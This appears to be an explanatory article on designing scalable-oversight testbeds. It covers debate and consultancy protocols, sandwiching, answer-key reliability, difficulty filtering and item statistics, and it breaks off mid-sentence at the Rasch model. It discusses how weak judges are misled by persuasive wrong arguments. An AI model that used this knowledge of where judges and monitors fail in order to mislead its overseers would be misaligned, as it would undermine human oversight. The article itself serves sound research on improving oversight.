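# Building Scalable-Oversight Testbeds with Measured Difficulty and Distractors

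## What an oversight testbed is and what can be measured about its questions

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the output unaided. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind of answer they rate highly. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that are progressively harder for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as controlling a robot to do a backflip, but can still judge the result. Scalable oversight concerns the hardest tasks, where answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice without help.

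Most proposals for helping the supervisor involve using AI systems to examine the work of other AI systems. To find out whether such help works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the supervisor does not. An oversight testbed consists of these questions and the answer options, judges, assisting models and scoring rules that researchers use to evaluate an oversight method, and any result about the method depends on all of these parts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), for example, used 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics exercises, and paired each with a machine-written wrong answer. Stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued over the answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as judge.

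### One question, two debaters and a judge

In one invented item, a science fiction story of about 5,000 words ends with a rescue ship turning back from a moon, and the question is why Captain Orley refuses to land. The two options are that he has worked out that the distress call is a lure, or that he believes a fever has already killed the colonists. The story supports the first option.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates in which a judge had to choose the right answer to a question about a story that only the two debaters had read. People filled all the roles, except in some conditions where GPT-4 did the arguing. Each debater defended one answer, chosen at random, and could support claims with short excerpts that the software marked as genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and on every turn, and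 decided when to stop. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was of little use, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

A future AI system may know a great deal that its supervisor does not, and hiding the story from the judge creates a similar gap in knowledge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, reading comprehension became a common proxy because repeatable test settings are hard to find. But a judge who lacks only the text may reason as well as the debaters, while future supervisors may not reason as well as the AI systems they oversee. Some testbeds therefore hide nothing and rely on a difference in ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological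 developments before judges who were either lay people or models, most of them weaker.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

A protocol is the set of rules by which stronger models help the judge or try to persuade them. In debate, two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the Orley debate, the side defending the fever can quote a passage in which a colonist coughs over the radio. The other side can reply with a later passage in which Orley notices that the same cough recurs every forty seconds, as it would on a recording. A judge who had seen only the first excerpt would probably have gone wrong. (The word has another use in machine learning, for methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate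 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates these from debate before a judge, which is the only sense that matters for oversight.)

In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as the baseline that debate should beat. They chose the consultant's side at random, with even odds, which is called assigned consultancy. Random assignment makes it a deliberately bad case of RLHF, in which the only expert is knowledgeable and persuasive but wrong half the time. It also keeps the odds between the two answers even, as they are in debate, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

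In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right as often as the consultant is. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open and assigned consultancy across nine tasks. The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and on 84% of the text-only questions without one, and a judge could match those figures by agreeing every time. The paper therefore also reports the judge's accuracy separately for cases where the consultant chose the right answer and cases where it chose a wrong one.

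Researchers disagree about whether assigned or open consultancy is the fairer comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* objects that assignment can make consultancy artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given. Kenton and colleagues grant that the assigned version is probably an easy baseline to beat. But people worry about oversight because experts may set out to mislead, and assigned consultancy guarantees that the experiment includes such cases. Open consultancy is closer to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. The choice should therefore depend on whether the experiment is meant to support a claim about adversarial experts or ordinary ones. Debate also has an open form, in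 which one debater picks a side and the opponent takes the other.

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the options and chooses without an expert's help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, called such a judge naive, so the judge's accuracy is the naive baseline. They also gave judges the full story to obtain an informed topline, which is roughly the best accuracy a judge without the story could hope to reach through someone else's arguments. Where a testbed hides no text, the topline has to come from judges with the relevant expertise. Carro and colleagues obtained their baseline by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate. This records each judge's starting point, which a separate group of unaided judges cannot provide.

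### Sandwiching

Somebody can answer the Orley question reliably, but the unaided judge cannot, and every item in a testbed needs this property. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design based on it, called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

The design places a model's abilities between those of two groups of people. Experts can do the task and recognise good work on it. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably provide it. Non-experts lack some of the knowledge or skill, and must get the model to perform reliably without help from the experts or anything the experts have already written. The experts grade the outcome at the end. Cotra gave the example of trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, using people with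 no clinical training and no access to the medical literature. If they succeeded with a method that also worked on other tasks, there would be some reason to trust the method where no experts exist.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and recorded answers replaced the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. The other was about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. All questions had four options. Participants averaged 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the story questions without help, and 75% and 77% with the model's help. Published estimates for experts were 90% and 93.5%, though the 90% was a hypothesised score for a committee of experts and had never been measured.

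The model's lead over the unaided participants was smaller than the idea of sandwiching suggests. Asked the exam questions directly, the model scored 57%, the same as the participants. It reached 66% only when the researchers gave it worked examples, had it reason step by step and selected the best of 20 attempts. But the unaided participants also reached 66% when the researchers pooled their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. Whether the 100 questions sandwich the model between unaided participants and experts therefore depends on how one measures the performance of each.

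### What a test designer would ask about the question

Exam designers call a question together with its options an item. The option recorded as correct is the key, and a wrong option offered alongside it is a distractor. In the Orley item, the lure is the key and the fever is a distractor. *ItemSight*, a report on software for analysing medical exams, gives a typical case. A young man has sudden chest pain and breathlessness after lifting weights, and the X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The key is spontaneous pneumothorax, and the distractors are pulmonary embolism, heart attack and asthma. Each distractor accounts for some of the symptoms, so a student with partial knowledge may well choose it. The fever is plausible for a similar reason, because the story contains a coughing colonist. If the wrong option had been that Orley is allergic to moons, judges would have picked the key without knowing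 the plot. A distractor functions when a meaningful share of judges choose it, and weaker judges choose it more often than stronger ones.

Item difficulty is how rarely a stated group of judges, under stated conditions, gets an item right. The "difficulty index" usually used for exams, as *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* explains, is instead the percentage of students who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy item, and some writers sensibly call it the ease index. The article gives a recommended range of 30% to 70%. That range does not suit an item with two options, where blind guessing already gives 50%. If only 30% of judges choose the key over a single distractor, something is steering them to the wrong answer, or the key itself is mistaken.

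ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* describes an item's discrimination as how sharply it differentiates "between generally strong and generally weak test takers", who in this case are the judges. Suppose that 40 judges each watch a different debate about Orley, and that the researcher ranks them by their accuracy on all the other items. If 18 of the top 20 choose the lure and only 11 of the bottom 20 do, the item discriminates well. If 14 in each half choose it, the item doesn't distinguish better judges from worse ones. Without the debates, none of the 40 can know why Orley turned back, so the two halves should do about equally well and the discrimination should fall to roughly zero, even though the item's wording is the same.

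### Difficult for whom, and under what conditions

The standard figures for difficulty and discrimination also depend on the sample of people who took the test, as Hambleton and Jones (1993) note in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, a teaching module for test developers. The figures are most useful when that sample resembles the population the test is intended for. For an oversight testbed, that population is whichever judges the experiment is about. Item response theory, the module's other subject, is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' properties together, partly to reduce this dependence on the sample.

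Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks and left one person out of each set of results. Without the model, one of the two excluded people scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the timed stories, both above the model's best scores. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but they attributed the scores to an unusual talent for trivia in one case and for speed-reading in the other. The items posed no oversight problem for these two people. Leaving them out was defensible, but the paper acknowledges that doing so made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help does no good.

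The gap between human and model judges can be larger still. On the claims that Carro and colleagues wrote, people in the debate condition chose correctly 41% of the time before reading any argument. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, with no instructions about what to believe, chose correctly about 85% of the time before any debate. Some of the difference comes from the study's design, which balanced the human group so that about half began with a mistaken general view of the topic. Even so, a researcher who measured the difficulty of these claims on people could not assume they would be equally difficult for GPT-5.2 as judge.

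Work outside oversight also suggests that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to model difficulty. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. Three attempts per puzzle give only a rough measure of human difficulty, but there are too many exceptions to ignore. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) is closer to the judge's job because it covers the marking of short written answers. It found that the answers on which human markers disagreed were not reliably the ones that models marked badly. Asking a strong model to estimate what others will find hard is also unreliable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models tended to agree with one another about difficulty but not with actual students, apparently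 because they could not set their own knowledge aside.

A question's difficulty depends as much on the judging conditions as on the judges. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges scored 48% on story questions without the story and 92.5% with it. Both that study and Michael and colleagues' study took their questions from a subset labelled hard. In the latter, the label meant that most readers with 45 seconds of access to the story had answered wrongly. This is good evidence that a quick search of the text will not turn up the answer, but hardly any evidence of how hard the question is for a judge who never sees the text. Such a judge may be guessing just as much on the easiest question about the same story. A usable statement of difficulty therefore specifies the item, the judges and the conditions, as in "of 100 lay judges who saw only the question and the options, 52 chose the lure".

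### Two testbeds, one protocol

Suppose two research groups evaluate the same debate protocol with the same judge and debaters, each using 100 two-option items. The items fall into three kinds for this judge. Suppose also that the accuracies are exact, so chance doesn't affect the results.

| Kind of item, for this judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after debate | Items in testbed A | Items in testbed B |
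|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge nearly always right unaided | 95% | 85% | 20 | 80 |
| Judge guesses unaided, debate helps | 50% | 80% | 70 | 10 |
| Judge guesses unaided, debate does not help | 50% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| **Total correct, alone** | | | **59** | **86** |
| **Total correct, after debate** | | | **78** | **81** |

One group reports that debate raises the judge's accuracy by 19 points on testbed A, and another reports that debate lowers it by 5 points on testbed B. Both calculations are correct, and the difference comes entirely from the items. The two groups could even have started from the same 100 questions, since replacing 60 tempting distractors in testbed A with ones that don't fool this judge would turn it into testbed B.

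The example assumes that debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer, but real judges vary in how they respond to debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%.

Neither group could have detected the problem from overall scores. A total of 59 correct can come from the mixture in testbed A or from 100 items on each of which the judge has a 59% chance, and debate might affect the two quite differently. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to measure the judge's unaided accuracy on each item, using repeated trials or many judges of the same kind. For the ten items in the bottom row, they would also need to test judges who have the hidden material. If those judges get the items right, the answers exist and this debate protocol failed to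 bring them out. If they also split evenly, the items probably have no defensible key and should not count against debate.

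## Stating the claim and finding questions with trusted answers

Either testbed can be the right choice, depending on what the score is supposed to show. Testbed A can test whether debate helps judges who are guessing, and the 80 easy items in testbed B can test whether debate talks judges out of answers they already know. It helps to write down the purpose of the score before collecting any questions.

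### Writing the claim down

Test designers state and check claims about what scores mean using a method called argument-based validation. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) gives a standard account of it. On this account, researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than the test itself. They first write out the claim and every assumption needed to get from the raw answers to it, then look for evidence on each assumption. More ambitious claims need more evidence. The US professional standards for educational and psychological testing follow the same approach, and strong evidence for one assumption cannot make up for missing evidence on another under those standards. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the method to machine-learning benchmarks, where the argument has to specify a model, the evaluation data,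 a metric and a rule for turning scores into decisions. For an oversight testbed, it also has to specify the judges and what the assistant has that the judges lack.

A claim for a story-based testbed might be that lay judges who have not read a story choose the correct answer from two options more often after a debate between two people who have read it than after a consultancy with one of them. Kane divides the argument for such a claim into four inferences. Scoring goes from a judge's choice to the verdict that the choice was right, which assumes that the answer key is correct. Generalisation goes from these stories and judges to others like them. Extrapolation goes from the experiment to real supervision, where a judge may fail because the reasoning is too difficult rather than because someone has hidden a text. The last inference is the decision, for example to use debate instead of consultancy.

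Researchers disagree most about the extrapolation. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, recommends partial observability as a proxy for human limitations and calls for benchmarks in which the judge does not see all of an agent's actions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call missing information a poor proxy for missing ability. They argue that people can spot a contradiction more easily than they can make up for knowing nothing about a field, and that debate has often failed to help judges who have all the information. Whichever view is right, a testbed with hidden stories can support the claim about lay judges and stories, but extending that claim to judges who see everything and still don't understand it requires evidence that the two situations are alike.

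The right measurement also depends on how the score will be used. A researcher comparing two protocols needs the difference between them on the same items, and an item on which both do equally badly is mostly a wasted trial. A developer who plans to train a model on the judge's approval needs the actual rate at which the judge approves wrong answers, which is harder to measure. Those wrong answers should also resemble the ones a model would learn to give if it were rewarded for approval, which may be quite different from the ones a question writer would invent. AISI's call is mostly about this second use. AISI asks for benchmarks of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and includes tasks, such as research advice, that have no uniquely verifiable solution.

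### Hurried readers and patient readers

Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Bowman and colleagues all took their stories from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option questions about long articles and stories. Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it. Five timed readers then tried each question. They saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three to five people answered after reading the whole text with no time limit. Questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into the hard subset, and writers earned a bonus for hard questions that the untimed readers could answer.

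The patient readers' votes also determined the answer key. An answer needed a strict majority, and the writer's own label could not break a tie. The key differed from the writer's intended answer for 274 of 7,620 questions, or about 4%. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable, which removed about 12%. They also asked readers which wrong option was the best distractor, but used those votes only as feedback to the writers. Of the remaining questions, 49.9% were hard. To check the key, three new readers answered each of 367 questions with no time limit. Their majority vote matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

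The hard label is a poor guide to how a judge without the text will do. It is also only weak evidence that a question requires reading much of the text, since readers rated hard questions as needing at least a third of it 26.1% of the time, against 21.7% for easy ones. Selecting only hard questions also shifts the mix of texts toward science fiction, because 54.7% of the questions on Project Gutenberg fiction, which is mostly science fiction, are hard, compared with 26.2% of those on miscellaneous non-fiction.

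### Experts and people with a search engine

QuALITY's judges lack a text, whereas GPQA's lack expertise in the question's field. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) describes 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted use of the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. This is close to what sandwiching requires, because both groups were measured on the same questions.

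Experts, though, disagreed with the answer key more than a third of the time. When Rein and Bowman discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect, accuracy rose to 74%, which still leaves about a quarter unexplained. The experts may have lacked the exact speciality, the questions may have been too hard for anyone but the people who wrote them, or some keys may have been wrong. The percentages do not distinguish between these explanations. A debate that brought non-experts to 74% would match the experts' adjusted accuracy, so it would be a mistake to count the remaining 26 points against debate.

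The 34% comes from people working alone. It shows that half an hour of searching rarely turns up the answer, but not whether the same people could follow an explanation, an ability every protocol depends on.

### Solutions with the errors marked

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and a score that only counts correct choices will not show this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides five datasets of long solutions and arguments, with notes from experts or the research team on where most of the flawed ones go wrong. Researchers can use these notes to check both whether a judge rejected a flawed solution and whether it found the actual error.

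For GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to the 198 questions in GPQA's highest-quality subset. Specialists, most with PhDs, then reworked 165 of the drafts so that a non-expert might believe them even with time to look things up. For Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 inserted mistakes into expert-written solutions to mathematical and scientific problems. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and kept 95 of 187 questions. In four of these, the flawed solution still reaches the right answer by coincidence, so a judge who checks only the final answer would miss the mistake.

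CELS covers law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Models wrote arguments for both answers to each question, and at least two people with relevant expertise reviewed every sentence. In the surgical arguments, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. Recchia and colleagues classify those 479 as ambiguous and don't score them. This is sensible because many may be false alarms, but it limits the scored errors to those that both experts caught, while scalable oversight is most concerned with errors that experts miss.

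Two of the datasets also lack a newly measured human topline. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses the performance of OpenAI's o3 model as the "expert baseline" for GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA. The model received solutions already labelled correct or flawed and had to place the first error where the solution's author had placed it. This baseline helps check that the error's location is clear, but it does not measure how often a human expert would notice the error without being told that there was one.

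### Answers that a program can check

Researchers can sometimes establish the key by running a program. For Python650, another of the FindTheFlaws datasets, GPT-4 inserted subtle bugs into solutions to programming problems, and Recchia and colleagues kept only versions that failed the original test cases. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes may still have a bug in a case that the tests do not cover. Two programmers therefore examined each solution. On 32 problems they disagreed with each other or with the recorded label, and a computer science lecturer made the final decision. Two other problems were dropped because the output depended on which interpreter ran the code.

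The Lojban questions also have program-checked keys, since a parser confirmed that one of the two sentences was grammatical. But one reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that neither sentence was correct. The other reviewer explained that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. The parser consistently applied one view of the grammar, so its check could not show whether that view was right.

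These items are too hard only for a judge who cannot run the program. Anyone with a Python interpreter and the test cases can find most of the bugs in seconds without a debate, so the claim should state which tools the judge has.

### Questions on which strong models disagree

Jiang and colleagues put questions from three difficult benchmarks, including GPQA, to two pairs of strong models. For each pair, they kept the questions on which exactly one model's answer matched the key, which yielded 620 cases in total. Nobody has to invent a distractor for these cases, because each model starts from an answer it actually gave.

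Two weak judge models scored between 11% and 26% on these questions when working alone and choosing from the full list of options. After a debate, the judge is in practice choosing between two answers, one of which is right by construction, and guessing at random between them would score 50%. Debate averaged 49.2%, against 19.6% for the unaided judges, so the shorter list could account for the entire gain. An unaided judge who saw the same two answers would be a fairer baseline.

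The filter also discards every question on which both models give the same wrong answer. This is a serious omission for oversight, because when strong models share a mistake, the judge has no disagreement to alert them. The method also relies on someone else's answer key to decide which model is right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee a well-defined true answer for every natural disagreement. Their filter offers some protection, since it drops a question if the key is wrong and neither model gives the key's answer. If one model does give that answer, the question stays, and the method marks the model defending the truth as wrong.

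### Why hard questions look easier the second time

Several of these procedures keep or discard questions according to how particular people or models happened to answer them, and some of those answers are luck. Suppose that 60% of all hurried readers would get a certain question right. If five of them try it, the chance that at least three get it wrong is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32,

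so about 32% of the time QuALITY's rule would label the question hard, although most readers can answer it. The panel will have done badly on every question it labels hard, by definition. Fresh readers have no reason to repeat its bad luck.

| Share of all hurried readers who would be right | Chance that a panel of five labels the question hard | The panel's accuracy on questions it labels hard | Fresh readers' accuracy on the same questions |
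|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 23% | 30% |
| 60% | 32% | 34% | 60% |
| 80% | 6% | 38% | 80% |
| Equal numbers of all three | 40% | 27% | 40% |

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. The bottom row shows that the filter works, since hurried readers would get 57% right on the whole mixture and only 40% on the questions labelled hard. But the panel's own score of 27% makes those questions look harder than they are. Adding readers would help only slowly. A panel of 15 would still label the 60% question hard about 21% of the time.

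Using the panel's score as a baseline is a mistake. Suppose a researcher selects questions that a panel of unaided judges mostly missed, runs debates on them and compares the results with the panel's answers. With the mixture in the table, accuracy would rise from 27% to 40% even if the debates had no effect.

### Filtering against the judge under test

Researchers often select questions that a particular model gets wrong, a practice known as adversarial filtering. FindTheFlaws contains two datasets that use it. For Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 questions from a medical exam benchmark so that GPT-4 had answered only 20% correctly, which is exactly chance for questions with five options. In Python650, half the items pair a problem with a flawed solution, and every flaw is a bug that GPT-4 had failed to notice.

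The same GPT-4, if used now as a judge, would score about 20% on the medical questions. Recchia and colleagues set that figure by how they selected the questions, so it is a very poor measure of GPT-4's medical ability. It would also distort comparisons with other judges, because the questions were chosen for GPT-4's mistakes and not theirs. A different model of equal ability would probably score higher. On Python650, GPT-4 would approve nearly all the flawed programs and appear far worse at detecting bugs than it is, because the flawed half excludes the bugs it can catch.

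Running GPT-4 again removes the effect of luck but not this bias. Models tend to repeat their mistakes. If a false belief about a drug led GPT-4 to the wrong answer once, it will probably do so again. A protocol would then have to overturn a fixed belief on many of the items, which is a different task from helping a judge who is unsure.

The remedy is to use a separate selection sample, a group of judges who screen the questions and take no further part. New judges of the same kind provide the unaided baseline and judge under each protocol, and no judge sees the same question twice. With human judges, this mainly means recruiting more people. With models, a different model of similar ability, or preferably several, should do the screening, so that the surviving questions are hard for judges at that level and not just for one of them. If the claim is about a single model, researchers can screen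 on some runs and measure on others, but the result will then apply only to questions that this model tends to get wrong.

### Wrong keys look like very hard questions

If the recorded answer is wrong, knowledgeable judges will miss the item, and a filter for difficulty will keep it. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, that half of the other 960 get the hard label, and that hurried readers agree with a wrong key 15% of the time. A panel of five will then label about 39 of the 40 hard. Wrong keys make up 4% of the whole set but 7.5% of the hard subset, and there is only about one among the easy questions. A stricter filter would concentrate them further. (Another symptom is that stronger judges miss these items more often than weaker ones, which shows up as negative discrimination.)

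QuALITY fits this pattern. The fresh, patient readers disagreed with the key on 10.9% of hard questions and 3.0% of easy ones. Much of the difference is surely real difficulty, since even careful readers can get subtle questions wrong, but the keys in a testbed built only from the hard subset may still be less reliable than those of the full dataset.

Adversarial MedQA shows how hard the problem can be to resolve. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question, and on 97 of them neither chose the recorded answer. Either the clinicians or the key may have been wrong. Most of the clinicians had also trained in Britain, while the exam assumes American practice. Recchia and colleagues flagged the 97 as unreliable and kept the other 222, where at least one clinician had chosen the recorded answer. That test was lenient, because two people guessing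 at random among five options would match the key at least once 36% of the time.

The clinicians could also see GPT-4's long answer, which on most of these questions argued in detail for a wrong option. The researchers told them only after the first 149 questions that the set was unusually hard for the model. One clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and their agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The clinicians who gave the second opinions showed no such change. At least one of the experts seems to have been deferring to the model whose answers they were checking. An expert who reads a persuasive wrong answer before deciding is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

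Experts should therefore recheck the answer keys after filtering, when the share of wrong keys is highest. They should answer each question before they see the key or any model's argument. If they disagree with the key, they can then read the recorded explanation and say whether it changes their mind. When specialists reviewed GPQA's highest-quality subset for FindTheFlaws, they still disagreed with the question authors on seven of the 198 questions. Original GPQA reviewers had already expressed doubt about several of these.

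How much the remaining errors matter depends on the claim. If 4% of two-option items have the wrong option recorded as the key, two protocols with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 86.8% and 77.6%. The gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9.2, so the testbed can still show which protocol is more accurate. But a perfect judge would score only 96%, so a developer cannot use this testbed to find out whether a judge approves fewer than 1% of wrong answers.

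### When nobody can confirm the answer

AISI asks for datasets of problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems and show flat or inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. In its agenda, AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this. Such problems would be valuable because most benchmark questions stop being hard as models improve. But wrong answer keys can produce the same pattern. If the recorded answer is wrong, better models will give it less often, and if a question has no defensible answer, ability may make no difference to the score. A researcher who searches existing benchmarks for inverse scaling will probably find many of their errors. These datasets therefore need especially reliable answer keys, though experts may be least able to provide them for such problems.

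*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep benchmarking models without a trusted answer key. A model writes a question and answers it. Every other model then looks for a specific error in the answer, an ambiguity or contradiction in the question, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. Each objection must include evidence that a person can check on its own, such as a counterexample to a single step. A panel of models rules on the objection, and if the panel is not unanimous, people decide. One upheld objection removes the question, and an answer with no upheld objections counts as correct. In a mathematics test with eight models, the resulting rankings were stable and correlated well with conventional benchmarks.

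They acknowledge that the guarantee is limited. A verified counterexample proves that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives has only survived these particular critics with a limited budget for checking. If all eight models miss the same error, it goes into the answer key. Testbeds for debate have an additional problem, because the critic and the defender may debate an objection before the panel rules on it. An error that debate cannot expose could then be recorded as the correct answer, and a later experiment would score debate as correct for endorsing it.

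For now, the method is safer as a source of wrong answers than of right ones. Researchers could collect answers with a verified error, leave out the evidence of the error, and measure how often judges approve them under each protocol. To measure how often judges reject correct answers, researchers would still need answers known to be correct. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify some of these, though someone has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

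## Measuring how hard each question is and how well it separates judges

Once experts have checked the keys, the researcher can measure the items using a table with a row for each judge and a column for each item. Each cell is 1 if the judge chose the key and 0 otherwise. Each condition needs its own table, and none of the judges should have helped to screen the questions.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) names two frameworks for analysing such a table. Classical test theory uses proportions and correlations that anyone can work out by hand. Item response theory (IRT) fits a curve to each item. Both need the individual answers, so if researchers publish only total scores, nobody else can check their items.

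### Proportion correct

The simplest measure of difficulty is the proportion of judges, p, who choose the key. With n judges its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 15 of 30 judges answer a question correctly, the standard error of that proportion is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The true proportion for judges of this kind could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many judges.

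Errors of this size matter most when a researcher looks through many items for unusual ones. If judges had a 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, a group of 30 judges would still score 30% or less, or 70% or more, on about four of the items.

The standard error accounts only for chance variation in which judges took part. If all 30 judges read the same debate transcript, p applies only to that transcript, and another pair of debaters might argue the same item much better or worse. To measure how hard the item is for judges of debates in general, the researcher needs several debates on it.

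### Discrimination, worked by hand

Two classical statistics measure an item's discrimination. For the first, the upper-minus-lower index, the researcher ranks the judges by their scores on the other items, then subtracts the lower half's proportion correct on this item from the upper half's. For the Orley item, with 40 judges, the index is 18/20 − 11/20 = 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.13. Some test designers compare only the top and bottom quarters, which sharpens the contrast but leaves out half the judges.

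The corrected item-total correlation uses every judge's exact score. It is the ordinary correlation between judges' scores on one item, each a one or a zero, and their total scores on the other items. It is called "corrected" because the total leaves out the item itself, which would otherwise correlate partly with itself. In a test of 20 uncorrelated, equally variable items, each item would correlate with the uncorrected total at 1/√20, or about 0.22.

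In the invented table below, eight judges watched debates on 23 two-option items. The second column gives each judge's score on 20 of these, and the later columns show their answers to the remaining three.

| Judge | Right on 20 other items | Orley item | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
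| F | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Proportion correct** | | **50%** | **88%** | **50%** |
| **Upper minus lower half** | | **0.50** | **0.25** | **−0.50** |
| **Corrected correlation** | | **0.64** | **0.41** | **−0.64** |

For the Orley item, three of the top four judges and one of the bottom four were right, so the index is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The correlation uses the difference between each judge's score in the second column and the average of that column, which is 14. The differences are 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4, and their squares add up to 60. For the four judges who got the Orley item right, the differences are 4, 3, 2 and −2, which add up to 7. The correlation is that sum divided by √(n × p × (1 − p) × 60), which is 7/√120 ≈ 0.64.

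Item 2 has a lower index partly because it is easy. When only one of eight judges misses an item, the index cannot exceed 0.25. The index is therefore best compared only between items of similar difficulty.

### What a negative value suggests

The Orley item and item 3 are equally difficult for these judges, but on item 3 the weaker judges did better. The first thing to suspect is a wrong key. If the wrong option was recorded as correct, fixing it would turn −0.64 into 0.64. The wording may instead be ambiguous, with the better judges noticing a reading that the question's author missed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, reports that up to 84% of the items flagged by unusual statistics such as these had a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a grading bug.

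When a testbed shows the judge a single proposed answer to accept or reject, a sound question can still correlate negatively with judges' total scores. A judge who tends to reject answers does well when the proposed answer is wrong and badly when it is right. If most of the proposed answers are wrong, this tendency raises the judge's total, so the few questions with correct answers may have negative correlations. The researcher should calculate the statistics separately for questions with correct and incorrect proposed answers.

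Chance can also produce negative values. If the four correct responses to item 3 had been distributed at random among the eight judges, the correlation would have been −0.64 or lower about 6% of the time. A negative value is therefore a reason for an expert to reread the item, but does not by itself justify deleting it or reversing the key. Some of these items may be especially valuable for oversight. If the key is right and a debater's sophisticated but false argument led the better judges to choose the distractor, the item has exposed a weakness in the protocol.

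### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

Classical statistics work best when every judge answers every item. Since no judge should see the same question twice, the table of answers usually has gaps, and a judge who happened to get harder items will look weaker. IRT corrects for this by accounting for item difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRT's ability estimates stay on a common scale even when respondents answer different items.

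The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability P that a judge chooses the key as

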